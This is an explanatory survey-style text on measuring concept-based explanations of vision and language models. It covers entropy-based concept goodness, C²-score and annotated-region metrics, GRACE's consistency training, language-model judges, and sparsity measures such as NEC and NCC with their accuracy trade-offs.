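Computing precision and recall requires labels for which concepts are present in each input, and most concept sets in use lack them. For example, nobody has labeled every ImageNet photo with which of 15,000 words apply to it. Researchers have developed four kinds of substitute. The first measures how strongly an input's concept scores concentrate on a few concepts, the second how similar the inputs that activate the same concept are, and the third whether similar inputs receive similar concepts. The fourth uses another AI model to judge whether a concept is present. The first three measure properties that usually accompany relevance, and a method that reports "chef" for every photo of an empty kitchen can do well on all of them. The fourth checks for the concept directly but adds the second model's errors.

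### Concentrated scores

Tapli and colleagues reason that a suitable concept set should produce a few high scores for each photo, whereas an unsuitable one should produce scores that are all much alike. A kitchen photo ought to match some kitchen objects far better than others, but no term from Roman law should stand out. They call their measure the goodness of concepts. It needs no trained classifier, so it can expose an unsuitable set before anyone spends time training on it. The calculation has five steps:

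1. Embed the photo and the name of every concept with a vision-language model. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is the concept's score, *c*.
2. Subtract the mean score in the training data and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Keep the 100 highest scores for the photo, so that sets of different sizes can be compared.
4. Turn these scores into shares that add up to 1 with a softmax: *p*ₖ = exp(*c*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ).
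5. Compute the entropy of the shares, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, and average it over all photos.

Lower entropy is better. It is 0 when one concept's share is 100%, and its maximum is ln 100 = 4.61, when all 100 shares are equal. Entropy is easier to read as exp(*H*), the number of equally strong concepts that would have the same entropy.

Suppose a model scores a kitchen photo against four concepts, giving "stove" a 3 and the other three a 1 each. The share of "stove" is 0.71, the others have about 0.10 each, and the entropy is 0.92. If "stove" had scored 1.2 instead, the entropy would be 1.38, almost the maximum for four concepts (ln 4 = 1.39).

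Tapli and colleagues compared relevant, irrelevant and random concept sets on ImageNet100 (a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes), CUB (a dataset of bird images) and Places365. The relevant concepts were CUB's own attributes for CUB and, for the other two datasets, concepts GPT-3 listed for each class name. The irrelevant concepts were words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and the random ones were strings of random letters. These are the entropies, with exp(*H*) in brackets.

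| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 (39) | 4.31 (74) | 3.08 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.50 (90) | 4.49 (89) | 4.51 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.57 (96) | 4.55 (95) | 4.57 (96) |

The order is as expected on all three datasets, and it stays the same on ImageNet100 with the top 10 or top 250 concepts instead of the top 100. Roman law does slightly better than random strings, perhaps because the article's vocabulary includes ordinary words like "military" and "emperors", which fit some photos. The gap on CUB is small, even though bird attributes are obviously relevant to birds. This may be partly because about 30 of the attributes are true of any one bird. A perfect scorer that divided the share equally among those 30 would still have an entropy of ln 30 = 3.40. The measure therefore penalises a photo for having many relevant concepts, and entropies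 can't be compared across datasets.

A class-level version averages each concept's scores over all the photos of a class before selecting the top 100. Tapli and colleagues added it because a concept can be present in a photo and still have nothing to do with the class. On Places365, the entropy is 2.89 for relevant concepts and 4.55 for concepts from Roman law. If the photos in a class matched very different concepts, the averages would be flat and the entropy high, so a concept set also scores better when similar inputs match similar concepts.

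All the figures so far come from a vision-language model called SAIL, which Tapli and colleagues chose because its similarities are more spread out than CLIP's. With CLIP, which most concept bottlenecks use, the separation disappears. Relevant concepts and Roman law tie on ImageNet100 (4.479 and 4.480), and Roman law scores better on CUB (4.422 against 4.456) and Places365 (4.472 against 4.482). Roman law also scores better on two of the three datasets with a third model, FLAIR. Tapli and colleagues write that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts with every model and dataset, but their figures support this only for SAIL and, with much smaller gaps, for a fourth model, SigLIP. They warn that a single threshold can't serve for all vision-language models, but with CLIP no threshold would put the sets in the right order.

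Keeping only the top 100 scores doesn't completely remove the effect of set size. The top 100 of 370 concepts are a larger share of the set than the top 100 of 2,500, so their scores are more spread out and their entropy is lower. If every score were a random draw from a bell curve, the entropy would be about 4.42 for the top 100 of 370 and 4.51 for the top 100 of 2,500. Tapli and colleagues report 370 concepts in their CUB set and 2,500 random strings, so size alone could account for more than a third of the entropy gap between the two sets on CUB. A fair comparison would use as many random strings as there are concepts under test.

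The most serious weakness is that entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which concepts receive them. In the four-concept example, if the model gives the score of 3 to "chef" and only a 1 to "stove", the entropy is still 0.92. A confident mistake lowers entropy as much as a confident correct answer, so entropy is at best a rough proxy for how well the concepts fit the input. It can help to reject a set in which nothing matches, but it can't show that the highest-scoring concepts are right.

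It also seems to be a poor guide to which concepts in a set are bad. Tapli and colleagues created a set of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random strings, then repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, against 13.7% when they removed concepts blindly. The figures are hard to interpret, because about 25% of blindly removed concepts should have been random strings. Taken at face value, they mean more than four in five of the removed concepts were genuine attributes.

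### Resemblance among the inputs that activate one concept

Features from a sparse autoencoder have no names at first, so researchers usually start by checking whether a feature responds to one kind of thing. This is the second sense of semantic consistency, agreement among the inputs that activate one concept. Researchers can compare those inputs with annotated object parts, but *FaCT* gives examples of features that such annotations miss, including ship masts, helmets and the white blaze on a dog's face. Its C²-score instead uses features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. DINOv2 tends to give similar features to corresponding parts of different objects, such as the muzzles of two dogs of different breeds.

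For each image that activates a concept, the method needs two things: how strongly the concept is active, and a map of how much each pixel contributed to that activation. It uses the map to take a weighted average of DINOv2's features over the image. The result, *E*(*I*), describes whatever the concept responded to in image *I*. The concept's consistency is then the average similarity between these descriptions, with more weight on images where the concept is strongly active:

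consistency = Σ *S*(*I*) · *S*(*J*) · cos(*E*(*I*), *E*(*J*)), summed over all pairs of different images

C²-score = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

*S*(*I*) is the concept's activation for the image, scaled so that the activations add up to 1. The random concept has a random map for each image. Subtracting its consistency matters because some methods learn separate concepts for each class, and photos of one class resemble one another whatever the concept. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but averaged 0.40 within a single class. Without the correction, a meaningless concept would look fairly consistent if it were active for only one class.

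In *FaCT*'s main comparison, sparse autoencoder features had a C²-score of 0.37, while the individual channels of the network they came from had 0.09. Thirty-eight volunteers also rated how interpretable a selection of concepts was, and each volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the concepts' consistency scores. The rank correlation was above 0.4 for 33 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20. This is only indirect evidence that the score captures consistency, because the volunteers rated interpretability and the study's main purpose was to compare methods.

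The formula leaves out pairs made up of an image and itself, so the weights add up to less than 1, which limits the scores of rare concepts. A concept that is equally active on ten images can't score above 0.9, even if the images are identical, and a concept with 80% of its activation on one image can't reach 0.4. A low score may therefore reflect an uneven spread of activation rather than a mixture of meanings. The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. A feature for "yellow" might respond to a bus in one photo and a lemon in another. A person would find this consistent, but the feature may score low because DINOv2's features describe the object as well as its colour.

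A high C²-score doesn't show that a concept's name is accurate, because the calculation doesn't use names. *FaCT* examines a photo of basketball that the network mistook for volleyball, and describes two of the active features as "person with shirt" and "limbs". It then applies an existing method that matches features to common English words. The best of the method's three suggestions was "rugby" for the first feature and "flexible" for the second. A feature can thus be consistent enough for a person to describe and still be given a misleading name.

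Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, also report C²-scores, along with three measures that use annotated regions. Their sparse autoencoder works on each patch of an image separately, so it shows where a concept is active. They compare these areas with regions people outlined in the datasets PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff. The measures need these region labels but no concept labels, because nobody has to match concepts to regions beforehand. Two of the measures use intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index applied to pixels.

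- Locality takes each region in each image, finds the concept that overlaps it best, and averages the overlaps.
- Consistency looks for one concept that overlaps the same kind of region in every image. An image in which only the concept or only the region occurs counts as zero.
- Impurity is the entropy of a concept's activation across the labelled regions of an image. It is 0 if the concept is active within one region only.

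On PartImageNet, the model has a locality of 44.3% but a consistency of only 15.3%. Locality is higher because it can use a different concept for each image, and in a dictionary of 8,192 concepts, one usually fits fairly well. Consistency requires the same concept to fit across images, and even the best concept for a typical region does this poorly. Consistency is therefore better evidence that a concept has a stable meaning. Both figures underrate a concept such as "helmet" if the annotators didn't outline helmets, which is why *FaCT* abandoned annotations.

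Wittenmayer and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary.

| Concepts in the dictionary | Locality | Consistency | Impurity | C²-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 43.9% | 15.8% | 0.34 | 0.488 |
| about 8,000 | 44.3% | 15.3% | 0.33 | 0.465 |
| about 16,000 | 44.6% | 15.7% | 0.34 | 0.418 |

The first three measures are for PartImageNet and the C²-score is for ImageNet. As the dictionary grows, the C²-score falls clearly, while consistency and impurity hardly change. Locality rises a little, as expected of a measure that picks the best of all the concepts. Choosing a dictionary by C²-score would therefore mean taking the smallest, whereas choosing by locality would mean taking the largest. The differences between methods are bigger. Two earlier methods that also locate their concepts in the image had C²-scores of about 0.30, well below those of all three dictionaries.

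### Similar inputs, similar concepts

The third sense of semantic consistency concerns how the concept lists of different inputs compare. Peirone and colleagues train for this consistency and test it, using a method they call GRACE. GRACE computes the cosine similarity between the embedding of an image or video and the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. A small network multiplies each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, mainly to keep synonyms from all scoring highly at once. A softmax then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. GRACE rebuilds the image or video embedding by taking the weighted sum of the word embeddings and applying a learned rotation.

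SpLiCE, the earlier decomposition by Bhalla and colleagues, tries to make the rebuilt embedding match the original as closely as possible. Peirone and colleagues argue that this asks too much, because CLIP-type models place images and texts in somewhat different parts of the shared space. GRACE has two looser aims. The rebuilt embedding should be closer to its own original than to those of other inputs, and any two rebuilt embeddings should be about as similar to each other as the two originals were. Another term in the training objective favours short lists, and a final one deals with consistency:

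*L* = Σ *δ*ᵢⱼ *D*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the concept weights of two inputs, and *δ* is +1 if the inputs belong to the same category and −1 if they don't. Training minimises the sum, so it pulls together the weights of inputs in the same category and pushes the others apart. *D* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of shares differ:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *m*ₖ), where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*

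The divergence is 0 when two inputs have identical concept weights and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have no concepts in common. Suppose one kitchen video gets 0.6 for "stove" and 0.4 for "pan", and another gets 0.6 for "stove" and 0.4 for "sink". "Stove" has the same weight in both, so it adds nothing, and the divergence is 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28.

GRACE needs categories but not concept labels. For photos, the categories are the ImageNet classes. For videos, they are the "scenarios" in Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings. Each scenario describes the main activity, such as cooking or playing sports.

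Peirone and colleagues tested whether the weights reflect similarities that people notice. They used ConVisBench, a set of 610 pairs of videos that people had rated from 1 to 5 for similarity in each of five respects. For GRACE, they used the divergence between the two videos' weights as the similarity score and computed its rank correlation with the human ratings. They did the same for SpLiCE with a simpler distance, the sum of the absolute differences between weights. The last row of the table gives results for the underlying vision-language model without any concepts. All values are rank correlations multiplied by 100.

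| | Main action | Main subjects | Main objects | Location | Order of actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 54.0 | 60.9 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| SpLiCE | 51.3 | 47.7 | 62.1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| No concepts | 51.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 51.7 |

GRACE has the highest average, and its advantage is largest for location and subjects. SpLiCE does better for objects, which are probably the easiest of the five to name. The first row compares concept weights, whereas the last row compares each video with the other's written caption. Because the rows differ in more than the use of concepts, they give only weak support for Peirone and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts filter out irrelevant information. When they scored GRACE's rebuilt embeddings against captions too, the average dropped to 41.5, below SpLiCE's 44.7 and the original model's 51.7. The benefit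 evidently comes from comparing weights directly, not from better embeddings. DINOv2, which uses no text, correlates at 57.4 for location.

The result also depends on the vocabulary. GRACE scores 56.3 with all 2,139 words from the training captions, 51.0 with the 700 that remain after merging related terms, and 52.3 with a list of 414 concepts from GPT-5.4. Either shorter list removes most of GRACE's lead over SpLiCE, which scores 50.9, although Peirone and colleagues see these results as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of vocabulary.

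In a further experiment, giving the method more freedom to rebuild the embedding preserved more of the original model's answers but made its concept weights agree less with human ratings. With the vocabulary of 700 words, leaving out the rotation raised the correlation with human ratings from 51.0 to 53.9, but the share of the model's answers that the rebuilt embeddings reproduced in a test of matching videos to text fell from 77.9% to 67.1%. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map lowered the correlation to 48.3 and raised the share of answers reproduced to 79.9%.

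The raters in ConVisBench judged whether two videos were alike and never saw any concepts, so a method can predict their judgments well with concepts that are wrong for both videos. Listing "chef" for every kitchen video would raise the score, even if no chef appears. An irrelevant concept lowers the score only if it is active for some kitchen videos and not for others. Making the concept lists within a category more similar can also remove correct detail. A video of a kitchen with a dog in it should have "dog" on its list, even though most kitchen videos don't show one.

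### Language models as judges

The remaining approach is to give the concept and the input to another model and have it judge whether the concept is relevant. Before vision-language models were good enough for this, researchers tried it with text. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied concepts inside small language models, mainly Pythia-70M. Using 100 individual neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features, they tested how well automatic scores could replace human ratings of readability, meaning how easily a person can understand what a concept stands for.

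One of the scores came from a method developed at OpenAI. A language model is given a few passages that strongly activate the concept and writes a short description. Using only that description and some text, the model then predicts how active the concept will be at each word, and the score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations. This tests whether the description fits the inputs, so it concerns the first sense of semantic consistency. Li and colleagues' own measures, which concern the second sense, compute how alike the words that activate a concept most strongly are, together with the context words that matter most to the activation. The simplest version averages the cosine similarity between the words' embeddings. One feature, which responded to "north", "west", "east" and "South", would score highly, unlike another that responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation"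 and "musician". Two further versions count how often the words occur together in a large body of text.

Li and colleagues borrowed their criteria from psychological testing. A reliable measure should give nearly the same result when repeated and consistent results across different samples of text, with a correlation or similar coefficient of at least 0.9 for both. The language model's score failed the first requirement, probably because the model's answers involve random sampling. The two measures based on word counts failed the second, while embedding similarity met both.

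A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so the scores were also compared with ratings by three people. For readability based on the activating text, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the human ratings was 0.56 for embedding similarity and 0.54 for the language model's score. The people agreed with one another more closely, at 0.77 on average. Embedding similarity therefore matched the human ratings about as well as the language model's score did, and it was cheaper, since the language model's score cost about a dollar per concept at the time. A small change to the embedding measure, using the distance between embeddings instead of the angle, reduced its correlation to 0.19.

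Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much the model's output changed when they altered a concept. The readability measures had correlations of only 0 to 0.3 with the faithfulness measures, so how easily people can read a concept is a poor guide to whether the model relies on it.

These results are for a tiny language model and judges from 2023 and 2024. Recent judges can take images as input. Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and asked whether each of the ten strongest concepts was present. The share of "yes" answers estimates concept precision for those ten without human labels. Of the automatic measures so far, only this one would normally lower a list's score for including "rugby" for a basketball photo.

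A vocabulary of common words like "person" and "indoors" will get many "yes" answers by luck. To allow for this, Wittenmayer and colleagues also drew ten concepts at random from each method's vocabulary for every photo. Their own method's concepts beat its random baseline by 42.8 percentage points. MSAE, a hierarchical sparse autoencoder for CLIP, beat its baseline by 26.2 points, and Rao and colleagues' *Discover-then-Name* by 20.4. This is a sensible design, but the prompt was lenient. It asks whether there is "anything in the image that looks like the concept", so a white apron on a hook might count as a "chef". A stricter rule, like the one that rejects "Thailand" for a generic beach, would lower the absolute figures, and might not lower them equally for all methods.

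In the same work, the more recent GPT-5.5 judged 1,000 pairs of concepts in which one was supposed to be a more specific version or a part of the other, as "turtle shell" is of "turtle". It received five images for each concept, with the active areas highlighted. It first assessed whether each concept's images had something in common, so this step concerned the second sense. It found both concepts consistent in 727 pairs, and a clear direction in 376 of those. The direction matched the method's in 300 of the 376, or 79.8%. That percentage excludes the 624 pairs without a clear direction, so it isn't the accuracy across all 1,000 relations.

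*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such verdicts agree with people when models write the explanations themselves. Four multimodal language models classified photos after seeing one or five labelled examples per class, and explained their answers in formats that ranged from free text to lists of visible features and formal logic. A small reasoning model of the GPT-5 family then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Two of these correspond to precision and recall in the labelled setting. "Hallucination free" means that everything in the explanation is visible in the image (precision), and "textual groundedness" means that the explanation mentions all the salient concepts (recall). Other criteria include whether the number of concepts matches the image and whether the features distinguish the predicted class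 from the alternatives.

Three researchers scored 192 of the explanations by the same rules. The judge's rank correlation with the average human score was above 0.60 on six of the nine criteria. It was 0.656 for distinguishing features, although the judge had to rely on its general knowledge of the classes because it was given only the photo and none of the labelled examples. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues regard this as strong alignment that confirms the judge's validity, which seems too generous given that the correlation was not above 0.60 on the other three criteria. This agreement is enough for comparing averages over many explanations, but not for deciding whether a particular concept belongs on a particular list.

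A rank correlation also leaves open whether the scores are at the right level. A judge that gave every explanation one point more than people did would have a perfect correlation. For comparing two methods, this may not matter. But concept precision is a percentage with a meaning of its own, and a lenient judge makes it too high. The size of the error is easy to work out if we know how often the judge accepts concepts that are present and concepts that are absent:

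precision = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the concepts on a model's lists, and that it accepts 95% of concepts that are present and 15% of those that are absent. The real precision, meaning the share of listed concepts that are present, is then (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 56%, only slightly below the judge's 60%. If the judge instead accepts 40% of absent concepts and the other figures stay the same, the real precision is 36%.

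People can estimate both rates by checking a few hundred of the judge's verdicts, which is far less work than labelling a whole dataset. The sample has to come from the concepts that models actually activate, because random words are mostly easy to reject. A judge is unlikely to accept "giraffe" for a photo of a kitchen, for example. The false concepts on a real list tend to be things that often accompany the scene, like the chef, and a judge trained on similar photos and captions may well make the same mistake as the model it is judging. Some judges may make this mistake more often than others. Debole and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and Grounding DINO showed how much annotating models can differ, so acceptance rates measured for one judge can't be used to correct another.

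## How few concepts are enough?

Because long lists are hard to use, researchers also report how sparse their explanations are, but "sparse" can refer to the size of the vocabulary, to the number of concepts that have a weight for a class, or to the number that are active for one input. These quantities can differ enormously. SpLiCE chooses from 15,000 words and phrases but describes an image with 10 to 30 of them. LM4CV, a concept bottleneck with a deliberately small vocabulary, connects every concept to every class, so each decision involves the whole vocabulary. (Clarity's sparsity component mixes vocabulary size with the number of active concepts.)

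### Five ways to count

The simplest count is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a list. Researchers apply it to the activations for an input, the weights for a class, or the weights of a separate classifier trained afterwards. An L0 figure therefore means little unless readers know which of these it counts.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, count weights. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

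NEC = non-zero weights in *W* / number of classes

They compare models by their accuracy at NEC = 5, a level they chose so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. To reach it, they train the final layer with a heavy penalty on weights and relax the penalty step by step. They then take the version whose NEC is closest to five and delete its smallest weights until the average is exactly five. Because five is an average, some classes use more than five concepts.

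De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that NEC also limits the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 leaves at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Some classes need more variety than that. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include both peeled ones and ones growing in a field, which have little in common visually, although each photo needs only a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore count contributions to individual decisions. For one photo and one class, they sort the contributions by absolute size, *u*₍₁₎ being the largest, and find the smallest *n* for which

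*u*₍₁₎ + … + *u*₍ₙ₎ ≥ *τ* × (sum of all *u*)

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of *n* over all photos and classes. With *τ* set to 0.95, an NCC of 5 means that an average of five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution.

Rao and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the class score. This count resembles NCC, but it treats negative contributions differently. They lower the class score, whereas NCC adds up the absolute sizes of all contributions.

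Peirone and colleagues report cumulative reconstruction mass at *k* (CRM@*k*), which is the sum of the *k* largest concept weights for an input. All the weights add up to 1, so this sum is a share of the total. Counting non-zero weights instead would be useless for their method, GRACE, because its softmax gives every word in the vocabulary a positive weight.

The invented classifier below has two classes and nine concepts. The activations are for one photo of a kitchen, and they add up to 1 so that all the measures apply.

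| Concept | Activation | Weight for "kitchen" | Contribution | Weight for "bathroom" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.40 | 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| tiled wall | 0.25 | −2 | −0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| sink | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.40 |
| pan | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| chef | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| window | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bathtub | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
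| towel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The kitchen score is 2.10 and the bathroom score 0.90. The measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts in the vocabulary | 9 |
| Active concepts (L0 of the activations) | 7 |
| NEC | (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 |
| NCC, "kitchen" only | 4 |
| NCC, average of both classes | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 |
| Concepts needed for 90% of the kitchen score | 1 |
| CRM@3 | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.75 |

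The explanation of this photo has seven, five or one concepts, depending on how they are counted. Rao and colleagues' count is 1 because "stove" contributes 2.00, nearly the whole score of 2.10. But the score is close to 2.00 only because the other positive contributions (0.60) roughly cancel the negative contribution from "tiled wall" (−0.50). A reader who saw only "stove" would not learn that the tiles counted against "kitchen".

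NCC avoids this problem, but it averages over all classes, so in a model with 1,000 classes, 999 of every 1,000 values in the average concern classes the model did not predict. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can also be computed for the predicted class alone. That version is closer to what a reader sees, since explanations usually concern the predicted class.

Whether GRACE or SpLiCE uses fewer concepts seems to depend on what is counted. Peirone and colleagues trained sparse classifiers to predict a video's scenario, such as cooking or sports, from its concept weights. The number of concepts these classifiers used, reported as L0, was about 28 for GRACE and 633 for SpLiCE. For a single video, though, SpLiCE appears to use fewer concepts than GRACE. It had only about 38 to 42 non-zero weights per clip in their other video experiments. GRACE's 50 largest weights add up to 0.73 with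 its full vocabulary of 2,139 words, so more than a quarter of the weight lies outside the top 50. The comparison isn't exact, because SpLiCE's per-clip figures come from a smaller vocabulary.

The difference between 28 and 633 still suggests that GRACE's concepts separate the scenarios more cleanly. GRACE also scores higher on how far each concept serves a single scenario (53.9, against 8.9 for SpLiCE). GRACE's training uses the scenario labels, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but a version trained without them had almost the same L0 (28.5). However, the classifiers predicted scenarios less well from GRACE's weights than from SpLiCE's, with a mean average precision of 73.3% against 86.1%. GRACE's weights evidently lack some of the information that SpLiCE spreads over hundreds of concepts, or at least make it harder for a simple classifier to use.

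### Showing five concepts and using five

People often shorten an explanation by showing only the concepts with the largest contributions, but the model still uses all the others. To test how much the others matter, Srivastava and colleagues set all but the five largest weights for each class to zero on CUB and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Limit on NEC in training | Predictions changed |
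|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | NEC = 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | none | 49.21% |
| LaBo | none | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | none | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own model, which learns its concepts from labels supplied by Grounding DINO. LaBo selects concepts from a language model's suggestions and scores them with CLIP. For one bird, each of LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 to the class score and the remaining concepts contributed 41.25 in total, so the top five made up about 0.2% of the score. For the same bird, the label-free CBM's top five made up 63%. With LM4CV, the four largest contributions were between 89 and 101, but the concepts outside the top five added up to −171.5, so the displayed concepts did not show how much evidence there was against the class.

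VLG-CBM's 0.12% follows almost automatically from its design. Keeping only the five largest weights removes nothing from a class that has five or fewer, so predictions could change only because of classes with more. The result confirms that a list of five concepts is nearly complete for this model, but it doesn't show that those concepts are good.

The high percentages for the other models are only an approximate measure of how misleading their displayed lists are, because the test selects concepts by their weight for a class, whereas an explanation usually selects them by their contribution for a photo. A concept with a large weight takes one of the five places even if its activation for the photo is close to zero. A closer test would keep the five largest contributions to each class for each photo and check whether the predicted class stayed the same.

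*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of selection into the model. The model computes concept activations for the photo and for each class name, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the two sets of activations concept by concept. The class score is the sum of the five largest products, scaled by the sizes of the two sets of activations. The five concepts shown for a class therefore account for the whole sum.

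Shi and colleagues describe this as NEC = 5, but their limit is looser than the original. Srivastava and colleagues' definition gives a class about five concepts for all its photos, whereas the newer model lets a class use a different five for each photo. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that a class has far more than five concepts to choose from. They report an average ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of 5.67 for the text activations, and their explanation of the measure assumes that these are scaled to length 1. If so, a vector with *n* non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √*n*, and class names must have an average of at least 5.67² ≈ 32 non-zero concepts.

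This matters for comparisons at "NEC = 5". When both use the same CLIP model, Shi and colleagues' model classifies 70.5% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 59.7% for VLG-CBM. On CUB it is slightly worse (58.8% against 60.4%). Some of the improvement on ImageNet may come from the looser limit, which would help most with varied classes like the pineapples.

Limiting the number of concepts doesn't make them true, either. When Srivastava and colleagues also retrained the final layers of the other models at NEC = 5, the unexplained remainder disappeared almost entirely, but many of the concepts were still wrong or useless. For one photo, LaBo's five concepts included a "series of high, thin 'peeps'" and the statement that a yellow head "is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom".

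### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people recognise concepts by having each participant mark every concept on a list as present or absent in ten photos. The interface used these answers to update the scores of four possible classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photos for each class instead of concepts.

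| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct prediction of the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Participants spent more time on longer lists overall but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. This may be why recognition fell. Most of the decline had already happened at 16 concepts, though the study is usually cited for its upper limit of 32.

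That limit comes mainly from what participants said they wanted. In a second task, they saw how many of the model's predictions could be explained correctly with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the version they preferred. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Another 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4. Participants knew that shorter lists explained fewer predictions correctly, so the low share for 4 may reflect that loss rather than a wish to read more concepts.

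For the concept groups in the bottom row of the table, Ramaswamy and colleagues set each participant's prediction to the class that scored highest given the concepts the participant had marked. They used only photos for which the correct concept labels gave the model's actual output, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. All of these groups' errors in this row therefore come from marking concepts differently from the dataset's labels. The figures show that people can't reliably supply the inputs to such an explanation, but they are little evidence of whether people can reason with it. Recognising fewer of the concepts on a longer list hardly affected the final prediction, perhaps because the additional concepts had small weights.

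Most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study knew little about machine learning, and the team expects that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations. Shi and colleagues' more recent user study always showed five concepts, so it offers no evidence about the best length.

A person can go through all of a short list of concepts and use it to repair the model, a practical advantage that recognition tests don't capture. Rao and colleagues demonstrated this on Waterbirds-100, a dataset for telling land birds from water birds. In the training photos, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, while the test photos also include the opposite combinations. Rao and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each class and sorted the ten concepts by hand. Five were about birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks"), and the other five were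 not ("forest", "beach", "canoeing", "landing" and an unclear "clic").

Removing the five concepts that weren't about birds raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land, but fell by about two percentage points on the familiar combinations. Sorting ten names takes about a minute. With hundreds of weighted concepts per class, the same repair would be much more work, and removing the background concepts one by one might have little effect if many others carried the same information.

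### What sparsity costs in accuracy

VLG-CBM seems to show that a model can be sparse with almost no loss of accuracy. On CUB, it classifies 75.79% of the birds correctly at NEC = 5, and 75.82% on average over six levels of NEC from 5 to 30. The original network without a bottleneck reaches 76.70%. The label-free CBM, by contrast, averages 69.1% but reaches only 53.5% at NEC = 5.

De Santis and colleagues found a flaw in VLG-CBM's labelling that casts doubt on its result. Grounding DINO searched for a concept only in photos of the classes to which the concept had already been assigned. A detector trained on such labels can learn to recognise the class instead of the concept, and one or two concepts are then enough to identify a bird, even if their names are random words. When the researchers had every concept searched for in every photo, using fewer concepts lowered accuracy again. They compared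 this corrected version with other models at the same NCC, including their own M-CBM, which finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder and then trains new detectors for them on labels from GPT-4.1. ISIC2018 is a set of skin lesion photos in seven classes.

| Model | CUB, NCC = 5 | CUB, average | ISIC2018, NCC = 5 | ISIC2018, average | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
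| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Rao and colleagues' model | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Original network | 76.7% | | 79.4% | | 76.2% | |

The averages cover NCC levels from 5 to 30, and including the level of 5 makes them understate how much accuracy a model gains from longer explanations. Rao and colleagues' model is built on CLIP, not on the original network in the last row.

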